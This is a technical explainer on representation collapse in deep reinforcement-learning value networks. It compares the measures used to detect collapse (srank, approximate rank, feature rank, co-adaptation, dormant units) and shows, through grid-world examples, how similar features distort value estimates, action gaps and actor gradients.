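# Representation Collapse in Deep Reinforcement-Learning Value Networks and Its Effect on Policy Evaluation

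## How a value network is trained and what its features are

In deep reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error how to act and stores what it learns in a neural network. Many methods depend on a value network (also called a Q-network or critic), which takes a situation and a possible action and estimates the reward that will follow. Agents with value networks have learned to play Atari games from the screen image and to make simulated robots walk.

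Representation collapse is a fault that can develop in a value network during training. The network's last hidden layer turns each situation and action into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer computes its estimate from these alone. In a collapsed network, the features have become so similar that situations of different value get much the same estimate. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) reported in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the collapse gets worse the longer a network trains on its own estimates, and that it typically accompanies a drop in performance. It is harder to determine whether the collapse causes that drop.

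### Values in a small grid

*Frustratingly Easy Regularization on Representation Can Boost Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Su and colleagues, 2022) uses a toy problem small enough to work out by hand. An agent on a grid of 20 cells can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal cell gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0.

In the grid, the state s is the agent's cell, the action a is its move, and the reward r is what the agent receives for the move. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "take the shortest way to the goal". The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. Each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, which is 0.99 in the grid.

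The value Q(s,a) is the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterward. For the shortest-path policy, the first few values are quick to compute.

| Where the agent stands, and its move | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the goal, moving into it | 10 | 10 |
| Two steps away, moving closer | 0 + 0.99 × 10 | 9.9 |
| Three steps away, moving closer | 0 + 0.99 × 9.9 | 9.801 |
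| Two steps away, moving further off | 0 + 0.99 × 9.801 | 9.703 |

These numbers lie close together. He and colleagues single out two neighbouring cells, S1 and S2, of which S1 has the higher value, and ask whether an agent can tell them apart. With γ at 0.99 the best value in S2 is only one per cent below the best value in S1, so an estimation error of a little over one per cent is enough to put the two in the wrong order. (With γ at 0.5 the first three values in the table would be 10, 5 and 2.5, and nobody would confuse them.)

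Every row of the table after the first reuses an earlier row. This is the Bellman equation at work:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Q^π(s',a')]

Here s' is the next state, a' is the action the policy takes there, and E is the average over any randomness in either. The value of a state-action pair is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next pair. Although a value depends on the whole future, the equation relates only two successive pairs, and nearly all research on representation collapse concerns those two pairs.

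### Evaluating a policy and improving it

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes policy evaluation, which estimates the values of a fixed policy, from policy improvement, which changes the policy towards actions with higher values.

Evaluating a policy is easy with a table. All 80 entries (20 cells, four moves each) start at 0, and each pass replaces every entry with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed from the old table. For the shortest-way policy, the first pass puts 10 in the entries that lead into the goal, the second puts 9.9 in those one step further back, and later passes spread the values outwards.

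Now suppose a bad policy turns back in the cell next to the goal and paces between two cells forever. The agent never collects a reward, so evaluation gives turning back a value of 0. Stepping into the goal still has a value of 10, because Q counts the chosen action first and applies the policy only afterwards. Policy improvement therefore makes the agent step into the goal from that cell. At the next evaluation, the value of the move into that cell rises from 0 to 9.9, although the move itself has not changed. Because these values depend on the policy, the network has to fit new ones each time the policy changes.

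When the state is a screen image, there are too many possible states to list their values in a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead. The deep Q-network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) takes four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels and, in a single pass, outputs a value for each possible action. The number of actions ranges from 4 to 18, depending on the game. The agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for occasional random moves that keep it exploring. The policy needs no separate improvement step because it is defined by the network's current estimates.

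That recipe breaks down for a robot, whose actions are continuous quantities such as the torque on each joint. There are infinitely many of them, and finding the best would mean solving an optimisation problem at every time step, which *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) dismisses as too slow to be practical. The usual answer is a second network, the actor, which takes a state and outputs an action. The value network then goes by the name of critic. To improve the actor, the training procedure asks the critic in which direction a small change of the action would raise the estimated value, and adjusts the actor's weights to move its output that way:

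∇J ≈ E[∇ₐQ(s,a) · ∇π(s)], with the first gradient taken at a = π(s)

J is the actor's expected return, and the gradient ∇π(s) is with respect to the actor's weights. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes how this is done in practice, by minimising −Q(s,π(s)) with backpropagation through the combined critic and actor. The actor therefore learns only from the slope of the critic's estimates.

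Two actor-critic methods, TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), matter most for what follows. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates. SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action. Both methods are still in use. For example, *HypEMBER* (2026), a method for controlling dynamical systems, builds on TD3.

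### The loss and the target network

The agent's experience arrives as transitions: a state, an action, the reward, and the next state. For each transition the training procedure compares the network's present estimate with a target that it builds from the Bellman equation. Write θ for the network's weights and θ' for the weights of a delayed copy, the target network. The loss is

L(θ) = [r + γQ(s',a';θ') − Q(s,a;θ)]²

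The difference inside the brackets is the temporal-difference (TD) error. In DQN, a' is the action with the highest estimated value in s', while in an actor-critic method the actor supplies it. If the transition ends the episode, the target is just r.

Suppose that, in the grid, the network gives 9.0 to the move towards the goal from two steps away, and the target network gives 9.5 to the move after it. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 9.405, and the TD error is 0.405. A gradient step then raises the estimate Q(s,a;θ) a little, treating the target as a constant. The target is also wrong, since the true value is 9.9. Training towards a target computed from another estimate is called bootstrapping. In ordinary supervised learning, the targets are fixed before training begins, as Mnih and colleagues point out in the 2013 paper.

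Without a delayed copy of the network, each gradient step would shift the target along with the estimate. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, keep the target network fixed between updates for this reason, and their agent scored lower without it. *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Phased Actor* (2024) gives the usual names for the two ways of updating the copy.

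The "hard" way is a periodic copy: every C steps, set θ' equal to θ, and leave it alone in between. In one set of their Atari experiments He and colleagues copied the weights every 2,000 updates. The "soft" way is a running average, applied after every update or every few updates:

θ' ← ηθ + (1−η)θ'

The constant η is small, 0.005 in the grid world. At that rate, if θ were held fixed, the target network would need about 138 of these steps to move halfway to it. A slower target makes training steadier, but the value estimates of states that lead to a reward also take longer to reflect it.

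The target network is a complete second network, including hidden layers, so it produces its own features. Some measurements of collapse compare the current network's features for one state-action pair with the target network's features for the next pair, so the two sets of features are computed with different weights.

A replay buffer stores past transitions, from which training draws random batches so that the network can use each transition many times and does not learn from long runs of near-identical ones. In offline learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of transitions without collecting more. The update-to-data ratio is the number of gradient updates per environment step. Kumar and colleagues give it as 0.25 for DQN on Atari, or one update every four steps. Even at this low ratio, training with the 2013 paper's batch size of 32 draws eight transitions from the buffer for each new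 one added.

### The encoder and the last layer

The output layer of a typical value network is linear: it multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. That makes it natural to cut the network in two. Everything up to and including the last hidden layer is the encoder, which turns a state-action pair into a feature vector φ(s,a). What remains is a weight vector w, and

Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w

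The encoder can be arbitrarily nonlinear, but w is the same for every state-action pair. In the grid-world experiment, the last hidden layer had 32 units, so φ is a vector of 32 numbers, enough for the 20 cells to have linearly independent features.

Researchers call the encoder's output the representation because it replaces the state features, such as speed or distance to the goal, that engineers chose by hand before deep learning. The algorithm then only had to fit linear weights to those features, whereas a deep network learns both the features and the weights. Levine, Mankowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Shallow Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that treating the encoder and the last layer separately is useful in practice. During DQN training, they kept the encoder and periodically recomputed the last layer with an older least-squares method for linear features. This hybrid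 did better than plain DQN on the Atari games where they compared learning curves.

DQN's encoder takes only the state as input, and each action has its own output weights, so strictly speaking there is no φ(s,a). In the same paper, Levine and colleagues construct one by making a vector with one block per action, then putting the state's features in the chosen action's block and zeros elsewhere. Two different actions in the same state therefore always have orthogonal features, however poor the encoder is. The critics of TD3 and SAC take the action as an input, so the encoder itself has to give different actions different features. Similarity scores from DQN and TD3 may therefore not measure the same thing.

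Some similarity between the features of different states is useful, because a network that could not group states with similar values would have to learn each one from scratch. When Mnih and colleagues mapped the last hidden layer of their 2015 agent on the game Space Invaders, they found that screens that looked different but had similar expected reward lay close together. *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case, in which a single feature is enough for a single fixed policy. If φ is the value itself and w is 1, the estimates are perfect. In the grid, the feature would be 10, 9.9, 9.801 and so on. But linear weights on that one feature can produce only multiples of the same list, so when the policy changes and the values fall into a different pattern, no choice of w will fit them. Bellemare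 and colleagues therefore reject this representation and look for features that can express the values of many policies. An agent that is still learning has much the same need, since its policy keeps changing.

Similar features are a problem when the true values differ. If two state-action pairs have the same features, φ(s,a)·w is the same for both whatever the last-layer weights w are, so the network must give them the same value. Suppose the encoder maps the best move in S1 and the best move in S2 to the same vector, but their true values differ by one per cent. Training the last layer cannot recover that difference, so the encoder has to change. Nearly identical features are nearly as bad, because the network can separate their values only with very large weights, which also magnify other small differences between features.

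## What collapse means and how it is measured

Researchers use the word "collapse" for four different faults, and a network can have one of them without the others.

- **Rank collapse:** the features lie along only a few of the directions that the layer has room for.
- **Feature co-adaptation:** the features of a state-action pair and of the pair that follows it have a large inner product, which keeps growing as training goes on.
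- **Shrinking features:** all the features drift towards zero together, until the output layer has almost nothing to work with.
- **Dormant units:** individual hidden units fall silent and put out zero, or nearly zero, whatever the input.

### Counting the directions in use

The encoder's feature vectors for n state-action pairs form the rows of an n × d matrix Φ, where d is the number of units in the last hidden layer. The singular value decomposition of Φ finds perpendicular directions in the feature space, ordered by how far the features extend along them. The singular value σᵢ is the square root of the sum, over all rows, of the squared component along direction i. If all the features lie in one plane through the origin, at most two singular values are nonzero.

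In a trained network hardly any singular value is exactly zero, so a count of directions needs a cutoff. Kumar and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, use a measure called srank, or effective rank:

srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ to 0.01, so srank is the smallest number of directions whose singular values make up at least 99 per cent of the total. In their offline Atari experiments, the last hidden layer had 512 units, and by the end of training srank was often only 20 to 100.

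A close relative is the approximate rank, which Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, use to study PPO, an actor-critic method that learns only from experience its current policy has just collected. The formula is the same except that it squares the singular values:

approximate rank = the smallest k for which (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²) > 1 − δ

Squaring the singular values connects the approximate rank to principal component analysis, since the squares measure how much of the features' variance the leading directions reproduce. Squaring also gives large directions more weight, so the approximate rank tends to be lower than srank. The two are easy to confuse. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024), a survey of networks that lose their ability to learn, describes srank as a share of variance, but its formula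 has no squares.

Both measures compare the singular values with their own total. Multiply every feature by 0.001 and neither changes. The feature rank of Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a fixed cutoff instead:

feature rank = the number of singular values for which σᵢ/√n > ε, with ε = 0.01

Singular values grow as the matrix gets more rows, and dividing by √n corrects for this. The formula does not correct for the size of the features, so the feature rank goes to zero when they all shrink towards zero. Lyle and colleagues chose the formula for this reason.

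They also work through an idealised case in which srank is misleading. A value network has a very large number of output heads on one shared encoder, and the policy never earns a reward. The features of every state decay to zero, so the feature rank becomes 0. But under mild conditions on the environment, srank goes to 1, because the directions decay at different speeds and the slowest eventually supplies nearly the whole sum of singular values. This could be mistaken for one surviving direction, although the features have nearly vanished.

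### Comparing successive pairs

To measure co-adaptation, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *DR3*, average the inner product of successive features over many transitions:

φ(s,a)·φ(s',a') = ‖φ(s,a)‖ × ‖φ(s',a')‖ × cos(angle between them)

The inner product can grow because the angle between the two vectors shrinks or because the vectors get longer. The cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths, depends only on the angle.

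However, the length of the feature vectors matters for training. A gradient step that corrects the estimate for one state-action pair changes the last-layer weights w in proportion to φ(s,a), so it moves the estimate for the next pair in proportion to the inner product of the two feature vectors. When the vectors are long, correcting one estimate can substantially change the other even if the cosine between the vectors is only moderate.

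The definition sets no threshold for a large inner product, and in practice the DR3 paper checks whether the average keeps rising. He et al., by contrast, derive a limit from the Bellman equation and measure how far the similarity exceeds it.

### Counting silent units

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each hidden unit a score. Write hᵢ(x) for the output of unit i on input x. The score is the unit's average absolute output divided by the average for its layer:

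sᵢ = mean of |hᵢ(x)| over the inputs / mean of the same quantity over all units in the layer

A unit is τ-dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ. The paper describes the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but by this formula they average 1, so at τ = 0.025 a dormant unit has at most one-fortieth of the layer's average activity. The dormant fraction is the number of dormant units divided by the total number of units, counting every layer except the output. The rank measures usually describe only the last hidden layer.

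*An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test, counting a unit as dead only if it outputs zero on every input. A dead unit in the last hidden layer produces a column of zeros in Φ, so srank cannot exceed the number of live units.

A unit can be nearly useless without being dormant. Many networks use the tanh activation function, which limits a unit's output to between −1 and 1. If the input to such a unit is always large and positive, its output is close to 1 for every state. Klein and colleagues point out that this saturated unit has a high activity score but does almost nothing to distinguish states.

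### Five small matrices

The differences between the measures are easiest to see in matrices small enough to check by hand. Suppose an episode has four steps and the last hidden layer has four units. Each row below is the feature vector of one state-action pair, in the order the agent visits them.

| Name | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
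| Shrunken | 0.001, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.001, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.001, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.001 |
| Shared | 6, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 6, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 6, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| Doubled | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Faint | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.05 |

The measures below use δ = 0.01, ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.1. The inner product and the cosine are averages over the three successive pairs of rows.

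| Name | Singular values | srank | Approximate rank | Feature rank | Inner product | Cosine | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Shrunken | 0.001 (four times) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Shared | 21, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 110 | 0.99 | 0% |
| Doubled | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Faint | 1, 1, 1, 0.05 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 25% |

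Spread is the healthy case. In Shrunken, every feature is a thousandth of its size in Spread, and feature rank is the only measure that changes. The dormant fraction stays at 0 because each unit is still as active as the others. An output layer could still fit any four values to these features, but it would need weights a thousand times larger.

Shared has a large component common to all four rows and small differences on top. Successive features point almost the same way, yet srank is at its maximum. The three small singular values make up 3/24 of the plain sum, which is well above the 1 per cent cutoff, but only 3/444 of the sum of squares, which is below it. Hence an srank of 4 and an approximate rank of 1 for the same matrix. Ordinary principal component analysis would subtract the average row first, and then the approximate rank would be 3. (The formula above leaves the average in.)

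Doubled is the only one of the five in which different pairs have exactly the same features (rows 1 and 3, and rows 2 and 4), so the output layer cannot give them different values. All four units are active, and the inner product is still 0 because it compares each row only with the next one. A low inner product therefore does not rule out the fault that makes collapse harmful.

Whether a unit counts as dormant can depend on the threshold τ. The weak unit in Faint has a score of 0.066, so it is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025.

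The measures also respond differently to rescaling. Dividing every entry of Shared by 100 lowers the average inner product from 110 to 0.011 and the feature rank from 4 to 1, but leaves srank, the approximate rank and the cosine unchanged. If the output weights are also multiplied by 100, the network's value estimates do not change.

### Disagreement in trained agents

The pattern in Shared also occurs in practice. REM is an offline method that trains several output heads on one shared encoder, with randomised targets. For the DR3 paper, Kumar and colleagues trained it on Atari data and found that srank stayed high, while the inner products of successive features were large enough to count as co-adaptation. They suspect that the many heads keep srank high without making the features useful.

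The DR3 paper then added its penalty, which pushes down the inner products of successive features. In REM, the inner products fell and the agent scored better, but srank fell as well. In plain DQN, the same penalty made srank rise. Judged by srank alone, the penalty would seem to have harmed REM's features and improved DQN's. The paper also notes that an inner product can shrink while the rank stays low, because the features get smaller. The rise in DQN's srank is therefore an experimental finding and does not follow from how the penalty works.

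Cosines and inner products can also give different results. On Atari, the cosine between successive features was close to 1 for DQN, REM and CQL (an offline method that keeps doubtful value estimates low). These cosines presumably compare state features only, since the block-shaped features described earlier would give a cosine of 0 whenever the two actions differ. A cosine already near 1 can hardly rise, so it cannot track further co-adaptation. On the simulated robot Hopper, CQL's cosine fell during training while the inner product rose, so the angle between the vectors was widening as they grew longer.

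Dead units explain only some cases of low rank. Gulcehre and colleagues trained DQN offline on Atari and found that srank dropped to a single digit within the first few updates. Few units were dead at that point, so counting them would not have revealed the drop. Srank then recovered, but late in long training runs it often collapsed again, this time with many dead units.

Lyle and colleagues compared the feature rank with a more direct test of a network's capacity. They trained a saved copy of the network for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised one, then recorded the remaining error. In games with frequent rewards, networks got worse at this test over time, but their feature rank did not consistently decline. Feature rank declined consistently only in games where rewards were rare.

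The various rank formulas usually rise and fall together, though their absolute values differ widely. Moalla and colleagues tracked five of them through the same PPO runs, on Atari and on simulated robots, and found average correlations between 0.51 and 0.99. One of the five is an older measure, also called "effective rank", which takes the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values. For Shared it gives about 1.7, which differs by more than a factor of two from the other measure with that name.

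### Why figures from different papers do not compare

Batch size limits the measured rank, because a matrix with 32 rows cannot have a rank above 32, however good the encoder. Moalla and colleagues therefore use more rows than the layer has units. There is otherwise no standard sample size. Lyle and colleagues use samples of 1,000, 5,000 and 50,000 states in different parts of one paper.

The measured rank also depends on where the inputs come from. Kumar and colleagues sample them from the training data, whereas Moalla and colleagues use experience that the current policy has just gathered. An improving agent usually reaches more varied states, which tends to raise the rank even if the encoder stays the same.

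Layer width is the most obvious obstacle to comparing ranks across networks. Moalla and colleagues' networks have 512 units in the last hidden layer on Atari and 64 on the simulated robots, so a rank of 60 is a severe collapse on Atari but nearly the maximum on the robots. Dividing the rank by the width would help, but few papers do it. The dormant fraction is already divided by the width, and it stayed about the same when Sokar and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the width of a DQN network. However, it depends on the threshold τ, and the same paper uses τ = 0 to show that dormant units accumulate but mostly τ = 0.1 to test a remedy.

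The choice of activation function can change a measure of collapse more than the effect under study does. ReLU, the usual choice, outputs zero for any negative input, so a ReLU unit can die, meaning that it outputs zero on all the data. In Gulcehre and colleagues' experiments on two Atari games, replacing ReLU with tanh raised the final srank by about 67, and a learning rate ten times smaller lowered it by about 54. Dormancy seems less sensitive, at least in Sokar and colleagues' experiments, where changing the activation function only mildly reduced the number of dormant units. With tanh, a count of dead units means little because the outputs are rarely exactly zero and, as Moalla and colleagues note, the result depends on an arbitrary threshold.

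## How similar features spoil value estimates and action choice

A value network computes its estimate as φ(s,a)·w, so two actions in the same state can differ in estimated value only through their features:

Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂) = (φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₂))·w

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). This gives a limit:

|Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₂)‖

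The same limit holds for any two state-action pairs: if their features are close together, their values must be close too, unless w is very long. Pairs whose features are far apart can still have the same value, because a difference perpendicular to w does not change the output.

### How much difference the grid needs

In the grid world with γ = 0.99, moving toward the goal from a cell two steps away is worth 9.90 and moving away from it is worth 9.70, a difference of 0.197 before rounding. If ‖w‖ is 10, the features of the two moves must differ by at least 0.0197 to represent that difference.

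That is very little. Two vectors of length 1 at that distance have a cosine of about 0.9998. The cosine can even be exactly 1: let both features point along w, one with length 0.990 and the other with length 0.970, and the network outputs 9.90 and 9.70, both correct. (With features of length exactly 1, a cosine of 0.9998 is possible only if the output layer also adds a constant, as most implementations do. Without the constant, the features have to lie about 8 and 14 degrees from w to give these two values, and the cosine cannot exceed 0.995.)

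High similarity is therefore harmful only when errors are large enough to mask the remaining difference. Suppose encoder errors shift the two feature vectors by 0.01 each, in opposite directions along w. One estimate then rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, so the wrong move is rated higher by 0.003.

Similar features also make the difference between the two values slow to learn. If the two features are fixed at length 1 with cosine c, and every gradient step trains w on both pairs with step size α, each step multiplies the error in the sum of the two estimates by 1 − α(1+c) and the error in their difference by 1 − α(1−c). With α = 0.1 and c = 0.9998, the error in the sum halves in about three steps, but the error in the difference takes about 35,000. At c = 0.9, it would take about 70. In a real network, the encoder trains at the same time and can make the features less similar, so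 the delay need not be this long.

### The action gap

The action gap is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state. If every estimate is within ε of its true value, a gap of more than 2ε guarantees that the best action still ranks first. A smaller gap gives no such guarantee, as in the grid cell example with errors of 0.1.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Eating gives a reward of 1 but half the time leads to a bad state that the agent can't leave. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. Eating once and then always abstaining is worse than always abstaining by only ε, so an estimate that is off by ε can make the agent prefer eating. It then eats at every opportunity and loses ε/(1 − γ/2), or about twice ε when γ is 0.99.

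In the grid the loss can be far greater. Suppose the network ranks the actions wrongly only in the cell two steps from the goal. The agent steps back to a cell three steps away, where the ranking is right, so it moves between the two cells forever and never reaches the goal. Each wrong move alone loses only 0.197 in value, but the agent makes one every two steps, so the discounted losses add up to 0.197/(1 − 0.99²) = 9.9, the cell's full value.

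In *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration*, Farahmand, Precup and colleagues (2014) point out that when the action gap is small, confusing the two actions is more likely but the regret is small. That is true of a single decision, but not of one that the agent faces repeatedly. It is safer to rely on their converse point that even a rough estimate usually picks out the best action when the gap is large. A network with poor features can therefore still act well in a task where most states have large gaps.

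The size of the gaps depends partly on how often the agent acts. *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues, 2024) describes how gaps shrink in proportion to the time between decisions. In the grid, if each step is half as long and γ is adjusted to √0.99 so that rewards lose value at the same rate over time, the gap falls from about 2 per cent of the value to 1 per cent. A robot or a video-game agent chooses many times a second, and one choice rarely matters much, so nearly identical features for different actions may reflect nearly identical values.

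In the 2016 paper, Bellemare and colleagues also tested whether wider gaps help by changing DQN's training target to lower the values of actions the network already ranked below the best. One version, called advantage learning, scored significantly better than DQN on 37 of 60 Atari games and worse on one. However, the change also reduced DQN's inflated value estimates, so the wider gaps may not account for the whole improvement.

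Reversals are very common in practice. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, found that a single gradient update to a DQN variant on Atari changed the top-ranked action in about 9 per cent of states. More than 50 practitioners were asked how many updates it would take to change the action in 10 per cent of states, and their median answer was 1,000. Advantage learning widened the action gaps and substantially reduced the number of changes, which fits the argument above.

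Most of these reversals seem to do little harm. In Pong, the preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states with each update after the score had stopped improving. The changes can even help by making the agent try different actions. In many games it learned well without deliberate random moves. Schaul and colleagues found similar rates when they trained the network on actual returns instead of bootstrapped targets, so frequent reversals alone are not a sign of the collapse that bootstrapping produces.

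### What the actor needs from the features

With continuous actions, the actor learns only from the slope of the critic's estimate, and that slope also comes from the features:

∇ₐQ(s,a) = w₁∇ₐφ₁(s,a) + … + w_d∇ₐφ_d(s,a)

If the features do not change with the action, every term is zero. The actor's gradient is therefore also zero, and the actor's weights do not change.

The critic's values can look perfectly good in the meantime. Suppose it outputs 9.9 for every action in some state, and 9.9 is the correct value of the action the actor currently takes. The error on that action is zero, yet the critic gives the actor no direction. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, make the point precisely with a bound on the error in the actor's gradient:

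‖∇J − ∇Ĵ‖ ≤ L/(1−γ) × E‖∇ₐ(Q^π(s,a) − Q̂(s,a))‖, at a = π(s)

Here Q̂ is the critic, ∇Ĵ is the gradient computed from it, and L limits how fast the actor's output can change with its weights. The bound depends on the error in the critic's slope with respect to the action, not on the error in its value. If the critic is flat in the action, its slope is zero, so the error equals the entire true slope.

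D'Oro and Jaśkowski's method, MAGE, trains the critic to reduce both the TD error and its slope with respect to the action. This requires a learned model of the environment, since the action also affects the next state. On simulated robots, MAGE learned at least as fast as TD3 and the other baselines over the first 100,000 steps. This is evidence that the slope matters, but MAGE changes the training loss, so the result does not isolate the effect of the features.

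Sometimes a critic is flat because the true value is flat. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses a toy problem with one state and actions between −1 and 1, in which only actions very close to 0.5 earn a reward. The true value is flat everywhere except at the edges of the rewarded interval, so even a perfect critic would give the policy no slope to follow at most actions.

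The actor can still update when the critic's slope is small, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale gradients. A slope with the wrong sign is worse. In a bidding task in *Zero Collapse* (2026), the critic rated bids below a threshold higher than bids just above it, but the reference values had the opposite order. Smaller updates may not help, since they still move the policy in the wrong direction. The rewards in this task jump at the threshold, so the reversal may not have come from similar features.

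### Features that can no longer fit the values

The argument so far has compared two actions at a time, but rank collapse limits all the estimates together. The vector of estimates for n state-action pairs is Φw, which lies in the column space of Φ for any w. The dimension of that space is the rank of Φ. If part of the true value vector lies outside it, no choice of last-layer weights can recover that part.

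In the matrix Doubled, from the five small examples above, rows 1 and 3 are identical, as are rows 2 and 4. If the four rows represent the last four moves on the way to the goal, with true values 9.703, 9.801, 9.9 and 10, the last layer can do no better than estimate each identical pair at its average value. The estimates are then about 9.80, 9.90, 9.80 and 9.90. The average error is only one per cent, but the third move ranks below the second although it is closer to the goal.

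Kumar and colleagues measured this loss in the 2020 paper. They computed the optimal values for a grid world exactly with a table, then checked how closely a linear function of the network's current features could reproduce them. The fitting error rose steadily as the rank collapsed, and by the end of training the features could not predict the optimal values at all.

They also tried a version of the grid in which each state had its own separate input (a one-hot code), which makes it harder for the encoder to merge states. The effective rank ended only about five below that of a network trained directly on the optimal values. This time the fitting error fell during training, and the agent learned good policies. However, the new inputs may have helped in ways other than keeping the rank up.

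Nobody knows the optimal values for an Atari game, so Kumar and colleagues used the TD error instead. They varied the update-to-data ratio in Seaquest, and as the rank fell, the TD error rose and the agent's score levelled off. In other games too, the TD error was often higher where the rank had fallen further.

The TD error is weaker evidence than the fit in the grid. Its targets change during training, and larger or more varied targets can raise it even if the features are as good as before. A low TD error is also weak evidence, because the target itself includes a value estimate. In the grid, a network that outputs 0 everywhere has zero TD error on every transition except those into the goal.

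### Similar actions and similar successive pairs

Feature co-adaptation refers to similarity between the features of successive state-action pairs, which affects the Bellman update. It is easily confused with similarity between the features of different actions in the same state, which affects the agent's choice of action.

A network can give different actions in the same state similar features without giving successive state-action pairs similar features, and the reverse is also possible. If the features depend only on the state, and different states have orthogonal features, successive pairs have an inner product of 0, but the network cannot rank the actions in any state. If instead all good moves share nearly the same features, and all bad moves share another set orthogonal to the first, good moves are easy to tell from bad ones, but successive pairs on a good path are almost indistinguishable.

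For successive pairs, substitute the features into the Bellman equation (leaving out randomness):

(φ(s,a) − γφ(s',a'))·w = r

If the two feature vectors are identical, the only value that satisfies this is r/(1−γ). On a step without reward, that value is 0, but the move from three steps away is worth 9.801. The features must therefore differ, though again only slightly. The next move is worth 9.9, so with ‖w‖ = 10 a difference of 0.0099 can be enough, half the difference needed between the two actions.

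Training is more sensitive than this to feature similarity. Suppose both feature vectors have length 1, their cosine is 0.9998, the discount factor is 0.99, and the target is computed with the current weights w. A gradient step on w that raises the first estimate by 0.1 then raises the target by 0.99 × 0.9998 × 0.1, or about 0.099, so the TD error shrinks by only 0.001. If the second vector is 2 per cent longer than the first, the target rises by more than the estimate does, and the error grows.

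The average value estimate does not always reveal problems with the features. In the DR3 paper's offline experiments on two Atari games, Kumar and colleagues found that the average estimate under Q-learning stabilized while the inner products of successive features kept growing.

The two kinds of similarity are distinct, but errors in the Bellman update can affect the choice of action. Two steps from the goal, the correct move leads to a cell whose best value is 10, and the wrong move leads to one whose best value is 9.801. The action gap is the discounted difference, 0.99 × (10 − 9.801) = 0.197. If the network assigns the same value to the best moves from those two cells, the two original actions get the same target, and training removes the gap even if the encoder keeps their features well separated.

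The later moves in this example are two steps apart on the path to the goal. They correspond to rows 2 and 4 of Doubled, and the inner product of successive pairs does not detect the confusion between those rows.

### The critic separation gap

A more recent measure looks directly at whether the critic can tell good experience from bad. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, call it the critic separation gap. They sort a fixed set of held-out transitions by the total reward of the trajectory each one came from, then compare the top and bottom fifths:

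separation gap = mean Q over the top 20% − mean Q over the bottom 20%

The paper studies agents that train offline, then continue online after the original data are discarded. Part of each agent learns by behavioural cloning, or imitating the actions in its data. If cloning continues online, the agent imitates its own narrow recent experience. Islam and colleagues compared this with freezing the imitating part while continuing to train the critic. With one method, a simulated robot arm arranging two cubes succeeded in about 98 per cent of trials when that part was frozen and in none when cloning continued.

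When cloning continued, the effective rank of the critic's features collapsed and the separation gap shrank. Freezing prevented both. The cloning loss does not act on the critic, so it could have caused these changes only through the data the agent collected. Islam and colleagues believe that the feature collapse directly caused the smaller gap. The experiment cannot confirm this, because narrow data could have lowered the rank and the gap independently.

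The separation gap also differs from an action gap, because the top and bottom fifths contain different states as well as different actions. A critic that ignored the action could therefore still score well. The gap can also shrink without the critic getting worse. When a policy fails from almost every state, the true values under that policy are almost equally low for both groups, so even an accurate critic would have a small gap. The agents with shrinking gaps were failing in this way, so it is hard to say how much of the decline came from critic error.

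## Why training on bootstrapped targets makes features alike

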